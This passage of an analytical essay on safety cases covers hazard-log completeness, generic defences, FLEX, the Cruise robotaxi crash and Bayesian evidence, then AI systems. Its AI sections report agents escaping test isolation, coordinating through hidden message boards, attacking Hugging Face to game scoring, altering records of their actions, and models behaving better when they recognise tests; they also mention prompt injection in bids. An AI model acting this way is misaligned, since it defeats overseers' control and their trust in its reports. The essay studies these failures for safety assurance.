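2. the engineers have answered every unmatched hazard, exclusion, open entry and defeater in writing;
3. someone new to the project has made a final search from a different starting point and found nothing that would change the decision.

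If the final search reveals such a hazard, the engineers deal with it and another person searches again. Agreeing on the rule in advance matters because a reviewer short of time can easily persuade herself that the last search was good enough. If the two weeks end first, she should report that the review is unfinished and name the parts she did not examine.

Even a review that meets all three conditions leaves some doubt. Suppose that before the final search the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the log lacks a hazard that would change the decision, and a 70% chance that the search would find such a hazard if there were one. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a missing hazard falls to about 7%. Conlin and colleagues ask whether regulations should set the standard of proof for a safety case, and mention three possibilities: beyond all possible doubt, beyond reasonable doubt,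 or on the balance of probabilities. No search can meet the first standard. A 7% chance of a missing hazard easily meets the last, and might justify a month's trial with a few trucks, but it would be far too high for a nuclear reactor.

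## Defences that do not depend on a complete hazard list

A reviewer who still sees a 7% chance of a missing hazard can recommend another search or ask how much harm the hazard could do if it exists. In *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process* (2019), process safety consultant James Turner describes the same choice for companies, which can improve their hazard identification or build systems robust enough to cope with events nobody expected. The robust approach relies on generic defences, such as containment and emergency stops, which limit harm regardless of which hazard caused it.

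### Replacing the completeness premise

Engineers who rely on generic defences can argue as follows:

1. The system probably has hazards that are not in the log.
2. Certain defences act on the harm, or on the events just before it, whatever the cause.
3. These defences would work against the hazards that are not in the log.
4. Therefore, the remaining risk is acceptable.

The first premise, that the hazard list is incomplete, is easy to defend, since a second team nearly always finds hazards the first one missed. Engineers can support the second by examining how a defence works. The claim that the defences would work against unlisted hazards is much harder to support, because nobody can test a defence against a hazard nobody has described. The conclusion also depends on two figures that are judgements. If unlisted hazards would injure someone once in ten years without the defences, and the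 defences fail one time in 100, the result is one injury in 1,000 years.

Strigini gives a calculation that explains why the effort can still be worthwhile. Suppose that engineers are 90% confident that the chance of a mishap on each mission is one in ten million, but that it could be one in 100 if they are wrong. The overall chance is then

**0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³**

Nearly all of this total comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong, so further work on the one-in-ten-million figure would barely change it. Strigini suggests adding a backup claim, such as that the chance would be no more than one in 10,000 even if the main claim were false. The total then falls a hundredfold, to about 10⁻⁵, even though the engineers are no more confident in their analysis. A generic defence is one way to support a backup claim.

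### The main kinds of generic defence

| Kind | Example in the warehouse | What the engineers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on energy or reach | Trucks cannot go faster than walking pace | A slow truck cannot seriously injure anyone |
| Containment | A fence separates trucks from people | Nobody leaves the gate open |
| Safety margin | Brakes can stop the truck in half the available distance | Errors are smaller than the margin |
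| Safe state | A truck halts when something goes wrong | Standing still is safe |
| Monitoring with authority to stop | A supervisor can halt every truck | The supervisor notices in time and dares to act |
| Emergency response | Trained first aiders are on site | Help arrives before the harm grows |
| Gradual increase of exposure | One truck runs for a month before the other nine start | A small trial reveals the hazards of full operation |

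Speed limits, fences and safety margins depend least on foresight because they work without anyone detecting a problem. Supervisors and automatic stops work only if a person or a sensor notices that something is wrong.

A safe state can be unsafe in situations its designers did not consider. Under entry 12 in the hazard log, a truck brakes to a halt when it loses its signal. This is a generic defence because it works whatever interrupted the signal, but it also leaves trucks blocking the escape route when the fire alarm sounds.

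### Portable equipment at US nuclear plants

After the Fukushima accident, in which the tsunami exceeded the height the plant was designed for, the US nuclear industry adopted a strategy called FLEX. The *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, starts from the observation that events beyond the design basis are "essentially unlimited". It calls for plants to prepare for the two consequences that matter most to reactor safety, whatever caused them.

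The guide has plants assume that every reactor on the site suffers two losses at once. One is a long loss of alternating current from both the grid and the plant's own generators, and the other is the loss of normal access to the river, lake or sea that absorbs the plant's heat. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so without power and cooling water its fuel can eventually melt. The guide adds that "No specific initiating event is used." *Industry Perspective* (Sena, 2014), a set of slides by the head of a nuclear operating company, states the aim as "Solutions needed regardless of initiating event".

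The response has three phases:

1. Staff rely on installed equipment, and switch off less important loads to make the batteries last longer.
2. They connect portable pumps, generators and battery chargers stored on or near the site.
3. They receive further equipment from elsewhere, the first of it within about 24 hours, and keep the reactors cool until the plant's own systems work again.

The strategy works only if the portable equipment survives the event that disabled the plant. Under the guide, plants should therefore store it so that no single external event can reasonably disable the whole capability, for example by keeping several sets in different places. Boiling water reactors, one of the two main American types, need connection points for the portable pumps in separate parts of the cooling system. Off-site suppliers must also be able to deliver despite any single external event.

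The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the guide, with clarifications, as one way to satisfy its post-Fukushima order. Plants had to finish the work by the end of 2016 at the latest, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

FLEX is a good example of planning from consequences, because a crew connecting a generator does not need to know what destroyed the old one. But the guide also makes several assumptions:

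- every reactor shuts down successfully;
- no unrelated failure or attack happens at the same time;
- everyone on site is able to help;
- installed equipment that meets the design basis still works.

The last assumption is the most questionable, because the strategy is for events that exceed the design basis. If a plant's design flood is too low, its engineers could count on batteries and switchgear that the real flood would submerge. The strategy is also not explicitly designed for maintenance shutdowns, which according to the guide generally take up less than 10% of the operating cycle. The guide does call for pumps and connections large enough for those periods.

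### When layers fail together

Engineers often combine several generic defences and multiply their failure rates. Suppose a truck has a scanner and a pressure-sensitive bumper, and each fails to prevent an injury once in 100 dangerous encounters. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 encounters.

If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as worn brakes, that cause makes both layers fail once in 1,000 encounters. Separate failures coincide in another 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008, of encounters. In total, both layers fail in 0.00108 of encounters, or about once in 925.

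The table adds a third layer that also fails once in 100 encounters and has the same shared weakness.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |

With a 10% share, the third layer reduces the risk by only about 7%. Reducing the share to 1% makes two layers about five times safer. The company would therefore do better to spend its money on a second, separate braking system than on another sensor.

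Shared causes are probably a bigger problem for unlisted hazards than for listed ones, because engineers can separate layers only against causes they have thought of. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded both the emergency power supplies and the electrical distribution system. The storage rules in FLEX reduce this dependence by putting distance between the layers, which helps against many causes at once, but not when the layers share a maintenance contractor or a faulty procedure.

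### A robotaxi that pulled over

An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a test of the claim that generic defences work against unlisted hazards. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis there that were supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition" when something went wrong, usually by pulling out of traffic and stopping. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the accident from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. He notes that the industry defines a "minimal risk condition", despite the name, as only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

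A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who had stopped in the next lane, and the impact threw her in front of the robotaxi.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane; braking now would have avoided her |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
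| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect, but the car is already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a slowdown |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

She was seriously injured but survived. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the system had misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, so the car pulled over as designed, but in a situation that the manoeuvre did not suit.

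Two other defences in the same car limited the harm. The software had stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but it still braked because something occupied the road ahead. Later, her legs made a wheel slip, and the car slowed to a stop without detecting that anyone was underneath. According to one of the two investigation reports, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Unlike the pullover, both defences responded to a simple signal and did not need a correct diagnosis. This suggests that a defence is more likely to work against an unlisted hazard if it relies on fewer assumptions about what is happening. However, simple signals also cause more needless stops, for example when a wheel slips on wet leaves.

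Cruise had reason to want its cars out of the way because stranded robotaxis had blocked streets and emergency vehicles. Koopman suspects that criticism of this influenced the design. The accident refutes the claim that pulling over reduces risk whatever has happened, but it does not show that pulling over does more harm than good on average, because stopping in the lane carries its own risks, such as a second collision.

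Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The US road safety regulator NHTSA quotes Cruise's description of the defect, which was that the car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after some collisions. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly after a collision so that remote staff can check before it moves.

The warehouse engineers face the same problem, and they can avoid it by keeping trucks out of the escape aisles altogether. If trucks were instead programmed to leave the aisle before halting, one that drove on after losing contact could drag a worker who had fallen against it. Keeping them out leaves the escape route clear without that risk, and no software has to work out what has happened.

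### Conservative Bayesian inference

Experience can also support a claim about unlisted hazards, because an accident-free record is evidence against every hazard that would have caused an accident under the conditions the record covers. The rule of three gives the strength of that evidence but does not account for what engineers know about the design. Bayes' theorem can combine the two, but the usual method requires a prior probability for every possible accident rate. Nobody knows enough to supply all of these, so some have to be invented, and these can determine the result when there are few or no accidents on record.

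Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable set of prior probabilities that fits those beliefs. For self-driving cars, the assessor might have confidence θ that the rate of fatal accidents per mile is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. The regulator wants to know whether the rate is below a looser limit, p. If the car has driven n miles without a fatality, the calculation has three steps:

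1. Assume that a car that meets the goal only just meets it, with rate ε.
2. Assume that a car that misses the goal has a rate just above p. A much worse car would probably have had a fatal accident already, so one that barely fails is the hardest to expose.
3. Apply Bayes' theorem to these two possibilities.

The confidence that the rate is within the limit is then at least

**θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]**

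Zhao and colleagues set p at the rate for American human drivers in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε at a hundredth of that. The table shows how many miles without a fatality would give 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The figure for θ = 50% comes from the same formula.

| Starting point | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| Classical statistics, no prior belief | 275 million |
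| θ = 90% | 69 million |
| θ = 50% | 273 million |
| θ = 10% | 476 million |

The classical figure comes from a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Classical and Bayesian confidence mean different things, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effort involved.

With θ at 90%, the company needs only a quarter of the miles, but it must already be 90% sure that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that evidence for this could come from simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately. The calculation is conservative about everything except θ. Engineers can allow for missing hazards, without naming them, by choosing a lower θ. If they set θ at 90% because they trust an incomplete hazard log, the result will be too optimistic.

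The method also gives the amount of extra evidence needed when conditions change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in one city, and the company wants to make the same safety claim in another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% certainty it needs about 170 million more.

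An example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) starts with 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions. Adding up to 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises the assessor's confidence from 84% to about 90%, where it levels off because experience in the old conditions cannot remove the doubt about whether the new ones are similar.

The record also has to be detailed enough to distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can stop a car from carrying out a planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. If the log doesn't separate these failures, even a deliberately cautious calculation can give dangerously optimistic results. Separating them is difficult because when the monitor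 intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

### Increasing exposure in stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose expanding the use of a new type of system gradually, so that the risk stays acceptable while evidence accumulates. With this approach, a company does not have to prove at the start that the system will be safe for its whole life. Rushby uses this idea to explain the success of aircraft certification.

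Suppose the warehouse engineers are 90% confident that the trucks have no hazard that could cause an accident. If they are wrong, each hour brings an accident with some unknown probability q. After n hours without one, the chance of an accident in the next m hours is

**0.1(1 − q)ⁿ[1 − (1 − q)ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ]**

The engineers do not know q, so they use the value that makes the result largest.

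| Planned hours | Highest chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the clean hours so far | 0.4% |
| As many as the clean hours so far | 2.6% |
| Ten times the clean hours so far | 7.3% |
| Any number, with no clean hours so far | 10% |

After 6,000 clean hours, the director could approve another 600 at a risk of at most 0.4% and then reconsider. Approving 60,000 hours at once would carry a risk of up to 7.3%. Small stages give the company more chances to stop before many trucks are running with the same fault, though they do not make the trucks safer.

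The main weakness of the approach is that it gives no protection in the first hours, as the last row of the table shows. The company needs another defence during those hours, such as a supervisor walking beside the truck. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a driver in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact.

Some hazards also appear only at scale. One truck that halts during a fire alarm blocks one aisle and leaves people another way out, but ten trucks could block every aisle. A month with a single truck would reveal little about this hazard, so the clean hours would be weaker evidence of safety than the table suggests.

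Finally, somebody has to report surprises and act on them. According to Koopman, Cruise's required one-day report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company did not halt its fleet after the crash. Its chief executive called the event an "extremely rare" edge case. In a staged deployment, a company should decide in advance which events will stop the expansion and who has the power to stop it, because otherwise managers can explain away each surprise.

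### Whether generic defences still depend on imagination

One objection to generic defences is that people design them against events they have imagined, so the defences still depend on an incomplete list. The FLEX guide supports this objection. Its appendix takes 42 external hazards from an engineering standard and screens out 18 as irrelevant, minor or already covered by other rules. Plants then use the remaining hazards to decide how to store and protect the portable equipment.

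Toxic gas is one of the hazards screened out, on the grounds that it would not cut off both power and cooling water. But a gas cloud that arrived during a power cut could keep the crew away from the pumps, and the strategy assumes that everyone on site can help.

The same appendix contains the best reply to the objection. The standard's list leaves out solar storms, which can disable power grids by driving currents through transmission lines. A footnote in the guide mentions this and concludes that such a storm would not change the approach, because the plant's generators and other safety equipment should be safe inside reinforced concrete buildings. Even if the generators failed too, FLEX already assumes a long loss of both grid power and generators, so it would cover a solar storm despite the gap in the list.

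Engineers who plan from consequences therefore still need a complete list, but a shorter one. A nuclear plant can lose power in many ways, but only a few functions keep its fuel cool. The objection is strongest when the defence depends on a long list of conditions, as the Cruise pullover did, and weakest for a defence like a fence.

James Turner prefers to put the effort into better hazard identification. He argues that removing a source of risk is better than adding controls for it, and that changes are cheapest early in a design. These are good reasons to search first. But each further search yields less, as Turner accepts, while a fence protects people even from collisions that the searchers never considered.

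Engineers can also test generic defences without a list of causes. The warehouse engineers could deliberately trigger the defence in entry 12 by halting every truck at once during the busiest hour, and then walk to the exits. They would find the blocked aisles without knowing how the fire alarm was wired.

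## AI systems whose hazards appear after the analysis

The warehouse engineers can test a defence without a list of causes partly because they know what a truck can do. It drives, stops and carries pallets, and its designers wrote down those functions before anyone built it. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, start with no such description. They train a model on large amounts of text, largely by having it predict the next word, and then test it to find out what it can do.

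### Why a list made in advance falls short

A HAZOP team has to know what each part of a system is meant to do, because guidewords such as "more" or "late" describe departures from the intended behaviour. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that nobody writes a full specification of a language model's behaviour. Its abilities can change with the wording of a request, with further training on new data, or with the software around it. An analyst could have a complete diagram of the surrounding software and still not know whether the model would encourage a distressed user to stop taking medication.

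General-purpose models also have open-ended uses. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can assess the risks of such a model if its developer has not defined its conditions of use, because it has too many applications. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving, which describes the conditions a system is designed to work in, such as dry motorways in daylight. Analysts look for hazards within those conditions and ask how the system might leave them. That would make a hazard list feasible for a model that only summarises hospital letters. A company that sells access to the same model for any purpose would have to restrict its customers or make much weaker safety claims.

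A system can also change after its analysts have finished. Lee and colleagues note that companies often build products on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. A hospital could approve a booking assistant in March and be running a different model in April. Adding tools, such as access to email or a web browser, also changes the system. A model that can use any combination of ten tools has 1,024 configurations, and one more tool doubles that number.

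These are good reasons to expect gaps, but developers can still do much of the analysis early. Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for advanced AI that present a system as safe because its developer could not find problems at release. In aviation, they note, an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced the chance of harm throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. An AI developer could likewise consider hazards when choosing the training data or the model's design. Lee and colleagues accept that older safety cases also deal with uncertainty and changing conditions, but think AI differs mainly in where and when the uncertainty arises.

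### How developers look for hazards

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and managing severe risks. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), the frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method of identifying hazards.

Mylius tried STPA on a hypothetical system from an earlier paper, an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. An agent is a model that acts through tools instead of only answering questions. This one could read confidential code and use the web, and the company did not know whether to trust it. Mylius drew a control structure of 14 elements, including the agent, the people and programs that check its work, and the files it can use. He then asked how each command could be unsafe, and developed four scenarios:

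- the security team detects an attempt to steal code but delays the shutdown because of pressure to finish important research;
- a bug leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset;
- the agent persuades a human auditor that a suspicious piece of work is trustworthy;
- the agent hides notes in stored files, so that information survives a reset.

Only the reset involves a faulty component. In the last scenario, the designers had wrongly assumed that the agent would use file storage only for its task. These findings are useful, but they are ways of reaching a hazard that Mylius had already listed. He started from an assumed list of 18 hazards, published four of them, and concentrated on one, the agent sending confidential data outside the company. The exercise therefore provides no evidence about whether STPA would have found a hazard missing from the list. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA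 could find such scenarios, and recommends that companies try it on a small scale first.

Developers also have to decide which harms count. Feakins and colleagues discuss a proposal that safety cases cover only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides. Like a cut-off by probability, a cut-off by severity can exclude harms that are large in total. A thousand incidents costing $10 million each would do $10 billion of damage, but none would reach the threshold. In their own illustration, Feakins and colleagues argue from two hazardous events without a premise that these are the only ones.

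Companies may also rely on the framework itself. In a survey of AI safety arguments, Lee and colleagues give the example of arguing that a system follows the company's framework and that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". The second claim is true only if the framework covers every risk that matters, so it contains a completeness premise.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. A score of 0% means that a framework does not mention a criterion's subject, and 10% means that it barely does.

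| What the graders looked for | Scores of the 12 companies |
|---|---|
| Covers the known areas of risk | Highest: OpenAI 63%, Google DeepMind 43% |
| Justifies the areas it leaves out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10% |
| Commits to an open-ended search for unknown risks | All between 0% and 10% |
| Describes how risks could lead to harm | 4% to 41%, with Meta highest |
| Risk identification as a whole | 7% to 32%, median 16% |

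Most AI companies track two to four risk areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and do not explain why they chose those. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, one of which is that it must be measurable, but do not show how the excluded risks fail to meet those criteria. Requiring risks to be measurable can exclude serious ones that are hard to quantify, like the software errors in the Therac-25.

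Cohere, a Canadian developer, excludes nuclear and radiological risks and models that act or copy themselves without human control. It says that studies of how likely these are use immature methods and often don't explain clearly how the harm would happen. By naming the exclusions, Cohere lets outsiders challenge them. But poor research on a danger is not evidence that the danger is small, so Cohere's reason is an argument from ignorance. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi similarly treated a lack of tsunami records as evidence that the danger was small.

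The grades measure what companies promise in one document, and a company may search for unknown risks without promising to. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended testing in which people tried to provoke harmful behaviour, but it got no credit because the graders read only its framework. Three of the graders had helped to write the standard they applied, and SaferAI had contributed to G42's framework, which came third overall. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the grading. These points do little to weaken the result on unknown risks, because even a more generous grader would have found almost nothing about them in the frameworks.

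European rules ask for more. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but Stelling and colleagues explain that the developers of such models can use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, and that those who sign must submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under the safety and security chapter, a company compiles a list of the risks its model could pose to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. It has to take into account what it knows about similar models, what it learns from monitoring after release, and reports of serious incidents and near misses. Whatever that process finds, it must also assess four risks:

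- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The signatory then develops scenarios for each risk it has identified. It therefore can't leave out any of the four risks without saying so, and reviewing near misses can alert it to hazards its staff had not thought of. But the code does not set a standard for how likely the search must be to find a risk, so a signatory could follow every step and still miss one.

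### The discovery-driven pattern

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety arguments and put together reusable patterns for AI. They designed one, the discovery-driven pattern, for systems whose developers expect to keep finding hazards. Its top claim is that "AI system X is safe for interaction tasks in context C under control K." The developer supports this in four ways:

1. Controls limit what the system can reach, for example by isolating it and restricting its access.
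2. For each hazard found so far, the developer explains the cause and has put a fix in place.
3. Tests after the fix show that the rate of harm is below a threshold, with a stated statistical confidence.
4. The search for hazards continues, and its results can trigger a review.

Fixing every hazard found so far is the same as having a control for every entry in the hazard log, and it gives no evidence about hazards that haven't been found. A measured rate of harm can cover those too if the testers count every kind of harm in a realistic sample of use. Ten thousand conversations without harm would then support a rate below 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to 300 harmful conversations a day for an assistant that holds a million. If the testers count only the hazard they have just fixed, such as the model revealing its hidden instructions, the rate gives no evidence about other hazards.

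A commitment to keep searching for hazards adds nothing to today's list. Lee and colleagues also require "completeness of evaluation coverage" in the test evidence. To judge that, a reviewer would need to know everything worth testing for, so the argument still relies on a completeness premise, now about the tests instead of the hazards.

They would reply that AI safety arguments are moving from completeness to adaptability, so people can trust an argument because the developer keeps revising it, even if it is not exhaustive at any one time. This is a good defence when the first harm is small, visible and reversible, but a poor one for the harms that worry the companies most. Stelling and colleagues point out that some of these could be irreversible or global in scale, so nobody could learn from the first occurrence.

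The pattern's advantages are its controls and its narrower top claim. If isolation holds, it limits the harm from hazards nobody has found, as other generic defences do. Developers could strengthen the pattern by publishing how often they still discover new hazards. Suppose testers record 400 harmful responses, of which 30 are each the only example of their kind. By the Good-Turing method, about 7.5% of further harmful responses would be of a new kind, so the developer could not credibly claim that its tests had found every kind.

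Lee and colleagues have not shown the discovery-driven pattern working on a real system. Their case study uses a different pattern, in which the developer argues that the AI is no worse than what it replaces. In a government pilot, a language model replaced one of the two people who score suppliers' bids, and the claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. This comparison can miss hazards that the AI may introduce, even though it seems to avoid the completeness premise because nobody had a complete list of hazards for the human process either. For example, a supplier could hide text in a bid telling the model to award a high score. A comparison on old bids would not reveal this, because those suppliers were writing for people.

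### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Isolation failed in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in closed environments and switched off some safeguards to see what they could really do. Some agents reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said in a technical report the following month that the models were trying to solve the test's tasks, and that much of the activity came from an internal research model not intended for release.

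METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also investigated. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible, and they looked for ways to make the scoring program pass them anyway. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Together they completed steps that none could have completed alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments for the others.

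The table sets out what the tests depended on and whether anybody had described the corresponding hazard beforehand.

| Assumption | What happened | Had anybody listed the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet freely | Some did, from May onwards | Yes, OpenAI's controls were meant to prevent it |
| Agents cannot contact one another | They left messages on a shared internal service | Not among the risks OpenAI says these controls addressed |
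| Each agent works alone | Hundreds coordinated their work | The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case suggested investigating many copies of a model acting together |
| Every task has a solution | Some had none, and agents looked for ways to cheat | No published analysis named here did |
| Staff will stop a dangerous test | They let one continue after an alert in June | Mylius described a delayed shutdown, though for a different reason |

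OpenAI says its network controls were meant to deal with uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility of what each model did on the network. All three concern a single model and the outside world. OpenAI has not published a hazard log for the tests, so it may have recorded communication between agents as a hazard elsewhere. According to Stelling and colleagues, its safety framework did track models "undermining safeguards". That category is broad enough to include the whole incident, but it would not have led an engineer to check what the agents shared.

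Mylius, who was outside OpenAI, came close to identifying the hazard in a list published ten months earlier. The list included an agent creating unauthorised communication channels, though his example was a hidden connection to an outside service. His scenario of notes in stored files would describe the hazard if another agent read the notes. A reviewer checking the boundary of each test environment would also have asked which services the agents shared. This is some evidence that OpenAI could have found the hazard, though such precedents are easier to notice after the event. One of the investigators wrote a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but someone who knew that agents might exchange notes could still have been surprised that 700 of them organised an attack.

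### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had signs of the problem for two months. On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not find a file left a message asking other agents for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders to an alert traced unusual activity to one of the cyberattack tests and to the agents' improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

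On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the shared service. OpenAI shut that installation down and added protections. According to its report, the leaders of the response did not know at the time that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way to leave messages.

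The hazard was unidentified in early May, but people inside OpenAI had seen it by the end of the month. From then on, the information was split between teams, as in the disasters that Barry Turner studied. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several signs. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The repairs in early July addressed particular weaknesses in the shared service. If the responders had logged the hazard as "agents can communicate with one another", they would have had a reason to look for other ways agents could communicate before restarting the tests.

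The cause may also have been partly in the model. OpenAI reports that the agents which set up the new message board had trained while the earlier one existed. They may have learned to look for one, in which case no repair to the shared service would have removed the hazard. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address the causes.

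METR's report can't settle this. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI alone. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR accepted no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

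The discovery-driven pattern is vulnerable to the same kind of failure. It requires developers to explain and fix each hazard they discover, which OpenAI's responders thought they had done. It also relies on testing to find hazards, but here the tests caused the harm, so a developer who follows the pattern needs a safety argument for the tests as well as for the released product. OpenAI says that the guardrails on its products, which the agents under test did not have, would have detected the incident as unsafe.

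Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed something similar on 30 July 2026. Anadolu Agency reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. OpenAI's agents defeated their isolation, whereas Anthropic's account suggests that isolation was never properly in place. An engineer could have caught the misconfiguration by checking the test environment before starting, without foreseeing anything new about the models. Staff at both companies wrongly treated a test as separate from the outside world. Anyone who had argued in June that such tests were safe because no company had reported a break-in would have been relying on an already incomplete record.

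### When a model recognises a test

Developers find hazards in AI models mainly through testing, so the value of a clean result depends on how likely the tests are to detect a hazard that is present. Unlike a truck, an AI model may behave better during a test if it can tell the test from real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

Suppose a test would reveal a harmful tendency 90% of the time if the model behaved as it does in real use. Let a be the chance that the model recognises the test and hides the tendency. The detection probability is then 0.9 × (1 − a). The table shows the results of the earlier formula for a tendency that developers thought 30% likely before the test.

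| Chance that the model recognises the test and hides the tendency | Detection probability | Probability of the tendency after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 45% | 19% |
| 90% | 9% | 28% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% |

Running more tests helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them. Suppose 100 varied tests each have a 10% chance of exposing the tendency if unrecognised. If the model recognises none, the tests are almost certain to expose it. If it recognises 90, the other ten have a 65% chance, and if it recognises all of them, the developer learns nothing about the tendency. Misbehaviour in a recognised test is strong evidence of a problem, but good behaviour in one is little evidence of safety.

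In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues used 1,000 conversations and records of agents' work to measure how well models could tell tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison scored 0.92. Later models may do better. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it.

In the same year, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evidence that models behaved differently when they recognised a test. The researchers had trained the models to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Feakins and colleagues cite the resulting fall in scheming, from over 10% to under 1%, as an example of risk reduction, but the researchers warned that they could not rule out that part of the fall came from the models recognising the tests. Models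 took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of being tested, and more when the researchers reduced that awareness.

METR found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their tasks but joined it anyway. The agents knew that a program would score them and wrongly believed that it would read the records of what they had done, so they looked for ways to alter those records. METR found alterations, all small, in about 7% of the records it examined. Investigators who rely on those records are less likely to detect what happened, and improving the test's questions will not change that.

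To estimate the loss, developers can ask people or other models to tell test conversations from real ones, and rely only on the tests that those judges mistake for real use. Developers can also monitor real use, but this puts users at risk, so it is better done in small stages.

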